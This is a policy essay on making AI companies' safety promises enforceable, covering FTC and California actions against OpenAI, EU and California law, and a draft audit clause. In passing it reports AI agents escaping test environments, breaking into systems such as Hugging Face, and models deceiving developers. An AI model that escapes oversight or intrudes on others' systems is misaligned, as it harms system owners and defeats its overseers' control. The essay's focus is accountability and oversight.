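The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, but did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The request for marketing materials suggests that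 officials want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. That could lead to a case about broken promises, though the investigation doesn't depend on one.

It is hard to predict how far the FTC will go in enforcing companies' safety promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House task force on AI and, according to AI Central, has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors. Given his scepticism, he might be eager to hold companies to their promises, or he might see little point in them.

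### What California accuses OpenAI of

States have consumer laws much like the FTC's, and California sued OpenAI under its own on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Only part of the case rests on anything like a broken promise.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. These assurances were about what OpenAI was already doing. Under this law, the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a pledge to the White House or at Seoul.

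The rest of the case doesn't depend on what OpenAI said about safety. The state also argues that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single OpenAI out, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

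California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court may instead count every misleading message to a consumer as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

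The state also wants an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models. The suit may reveal information that no pledge has. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions about other incidents. Once the two sides in a case start exchanging evidence, a judge can order a company to hand over internal records, and its staff may have to testify under oath. METR's researchers could only ask OpenAI for data.

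California had obtained a firmer promise a year earlier. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced safety concessions that the office negotiated while reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarising a Politico report, describes them as a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A government has unusual leverage when a company needs its approval for something else. But the state's two claims in November were for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of that agreement. A company can keep a promise to have a committee review its models even if the committee misses a serious problem.

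Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before the state sued (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). But private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, which makes it hard for them to enforce a pledge whose breach hurt nobody financially.

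### Promises to investors

A company that sells shares to the public also has to be truthful with investors. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, Boeing told the public that the plane was safe even though the company knew of a continuing problem with a flight control system, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case without admitting the findings.

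Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are all publicly traded and covered by the September accord. If one of them told investors that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, it could face a similar case. The legal wrong would be the false statement, so a company that admitted missing the audit would be much safer.

Vague promises create little risk under securities law. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna, who had relied on its general statements about integrity and following the rules. The court considered such statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. Investors who sue over a fraud also usually need to show that it lost them money, typically because the share price fell. A company could skip a safety test for years without its shares falling, so securities law is likely to matter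 mainly after an accident.

### Voluntary terms with a legal duty behind them

In the European Union, a company that refuses to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI models still has to meet the legal duties the code covers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code, published in July 2025, describes ways to do this. A company that signs can point to the code to show that it meets the law, while one that doesn't has to show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

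The EU gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* said that officials would be able to demand access to models that pose systemic risks, and to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million on companies that refused. Tech Brew also warned that compliance was not guaranteed.

The code is more precise than the earlier pledges, giving a developer five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia. The code might not cover an internal research model that attacks a system outside Europe, but a developer with a routine for reporting to Europe within five days would probably find it easier to tell others quickly too.

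A California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer decides most of what its framework promises, but the law makes those promises enforceable, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, even if the promise had been in a document the law covered. The reporting rules also have gaps. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but it has further conditions. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody,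 so it may not have qualified.

The European approach is stronger against a company that wants to promise as little as possible, because the company doesn't set the minimum. When Twitter left the disinformation code, the EU could still fine it under the law behind the code. California's approach suits a field where regulators don't yet know what good practice looks like, since companies can try different methods and the state can hold each company to the one it chose. Both laws are too new to show whether they will get companies to keep expensive promises.

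### Can a government bind itself with a speech?

A government can sometimes bind itself under international law just by speaking in public. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The next year the French president and ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France because it had intended to commit itself, even though nobody had formally accepted the promise or given anything in return.

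The ruling is narrow. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, the court refused to reopen New Zealand's case because the original dispute concerned atmospheric tests. In 1986 judges of the same court decided that Mali's president had not meant to create a legal obligation when he told a journalist that Mali would accept a commission's decision on its border even if the line ran through its capital.

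A state's promise about AI could legally bind it if an authorised official made the promise publicly, in specific terms and with the intention of being bound. Most AI texts are deliberately worded to rule out that intention. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, for example, disclaims any legal force. Even if a government's statement were binding, a company that relied on it couldn't sue at the International Court of Justice, because only states can bring cases there. Other states often couldn't sue the United States there either, because it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

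Publishing a promise is easier than making it binding. A US law in effect since 2023 requires the State Department to send Congress the text of significant non-binding agreements every month and to publish them within 120 days. If a later government abandons one of these agreements, the public can at least read what was promised. But the law covers only agreements with foreign governments and other foreign bodies, so it excludes CAISI's agreements with American developers and the secret framework for reviewing new models, unless a foreign party joins. Congress could extend the same requirements to agreements with AI companies and allow officials to remove technical secrets.

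### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

A commitment needs a deadline, because without one a company that hasn't acted can always say that it will. The Seoul deadline seems to have made several companies act sooner. A commitment also needs a named recipient. A clause naming the official to telephone would have kept OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach from sitting unread in a public inbox.

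Outside checks help if the checker looks at the right thing. Inspectors did this when they checked tankers' ballast tanks, but the auditors for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, looked at management systems instead of pollution.

Exchanging things in stages protects the side that would otherwise have to deliver everything first. A developer might give a government an older model, wait for proof that the test machines were secure, and only then supply the next one. At each stage, both sides would still have something to withhold, unlike Ukraine after it gave up its last nuclear warheads in 1996. But staging doesn't let a party take back what it has handed over, so the early stages should involve things whose loss would do it little harm.

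The terms for leaving matter because a party can suspend a promise without formally ending it, as the US did with its technology deal with the UK. A better clause would require as much notice for suspension as for termination, and would make both sides finish work already under way.

The September accord's clause on audits has almost none of these features. It says that each company will work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted by The Western Journal. The National Law Review notes that the accord has no rules on auditors' independence or testing methods, no duty to publish the results and no agency to supervise compliance. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee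 the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". But the companies did not promise to send the person he appoints anything.

A version that outsiders could check might read:

> By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the company will have an outside auditor test whether its monitoring detects and stops AI agents that leave a test environment. The company will choose an auditor it has not paid for other work in the previous two years. The auditor will choose the tests and may examine unreleased models and logs and interview staff. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor will send its full report to the company's board committee and to the director of CAISI. Within 60 days, the company will publish the number of tests it failed and a summary that the auditor has approved. Each result will expire after six months, or sooner if the company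 makes a major change to its monitoring. The company may leave or suspend this arrangement only after giving 90 days' public notice with reasons, and it will complete any audit that has begun.

A journalist could check most of these terms from outside the company, whereas the original clause contains nothing comparable to check. If no audit summary appeared by 29 August 2027, 60 days after the deadline for the audit, either the audit was late or the company had failed to publish the summary.

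Several of the new terms follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, set their own criteria and have access to non-public information. It also recommends that findings lapse once their assumptions no longer hold, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

A well-written clause can't guarantee a trustworthy audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice had reached only the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible. An auditor could also choose easy tests to keep a client happy. The rewritten clause would reduce that risk if CAISI had experts who read the reports and were willing to complain,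 but this is doubtful because the agency has a small budget and no permanent leader.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

One objection to all these devices is that companies will respond by promising less. A lawyer who reads California's complaint may advise a client to stop describing its monitoring as robust, or to stop describing it at all. A company that had made no public assurances would be much harder to sue for deception, even if its tests were more dangerous than OpenAI's.

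Companies sometimes retreat from voluntary commitments, as Google did from its fact-checking commitments under the EU's disinformation code. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets the company set higher aims in the voluntary policy than it is willing to guarantee in the legal framework, but the law does not hold it to those aims.

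Whether enforcement is worthwhile depends on how much less developers promise when the promise is enforceable. Suppose developers voluntarily promise a government 30 days of access to each new model before release, but keep the promise 40 percent of the time and give no access otherwise. The government gets 12 days on average. An enforceable promise kept 95 percent of the time would have to offer about 12.6 days to match that. Fourteen days would be slightly better, and seven would be much worse. These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefit of predictability. A testing agency can hire staff and plan its work more easily around a reliable 12 days than around 30 days it may not get.

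The objection that companies will promise less if asked for a date or an auditor is weaker when their voluntary promises were already vague. A company that has promised only "robust" controls has little to retreat from. If a company refuses a date or an auditor, the government also learns before an emergency that it can't rely on that company. Where the law sets a minimum, as in Europe, a company gains little by promising nothing.

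Governments can also require a developer to report honestly on a promise without requiring it to keep the promise. A developer might set an ambitious goal, such as stopping any runaway agent within a minute, with no penalty for missing it. The law would require the developer to report its actual results and punish false reports. Raustiala and Victor thought the freedom of non-binding environmental agreements made governments more ambitious, and this approach keeps some of that freedom. Developers might still avoid goals they expect to miss in public, so regulators would have to choose some of the measurements themselves.

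### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has a chance to apply these lessons. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for the G20 group of major economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails". They are still broad aims, but three of them could become promises that outsiders can check.

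| Guardrail | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Each developer shows an outside evaluator twice a year that its staff can stop all running agents within a stated time |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A developer tells the victim and a named government contact within 72 hours of suspecting that its model broke into a system |
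| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Each developer gives a named institute 30 days with a new model before release, and the institute publishes the dates |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | No obvious test, so better left as a general aim |

Governments would sign the compact, but developers would have to carry out most of its terms. Each government would therefore need to set a date for turning them into national rules, as members of the Basel Committee did with their capital standard. Otherwise a government could keep its promise just by asking its companies to comply.

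Getting the G20 to accept such terms will be difficult because it works by consensus. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Most of the leading developers are American, so a text that Washington rejected would leave them out, and Washington might accept only a text with very little in it.

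The G20's record on AI points to the second outcome. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports that an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 found that the G20 never described AI governance as a race or rivalry. Turobov considers this a sign that cooperation can survive wider conflicts. But governments give up little by using cooperative language, and the best-known result, the G20's AI Principles of 2019, is non-binding. The United States and China agreed to that language while competing fiercely over AI.

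Britain could instead seek a general G20 statement and a detailed agreement among fewer countries. Burnham has said other countries can use the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. Britain could make continued help depend on prompt incident reports, which would give each member a reason to keep its word. That incentive would be weakest for the United States and China, which have the most expertise of their own. A group that included the EU would have more influence over American developers, because they want to sell in Europe and already face fines there.

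Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami (International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Britain could ask individual developers to adopt some of these standards in early 2027, with deadlines and a named contact at the institute, and publish which developers had met each standard. Leaders in Manchester would then know which terms companies had kept when a release was at stake, and could tighten or drop the others before signing.
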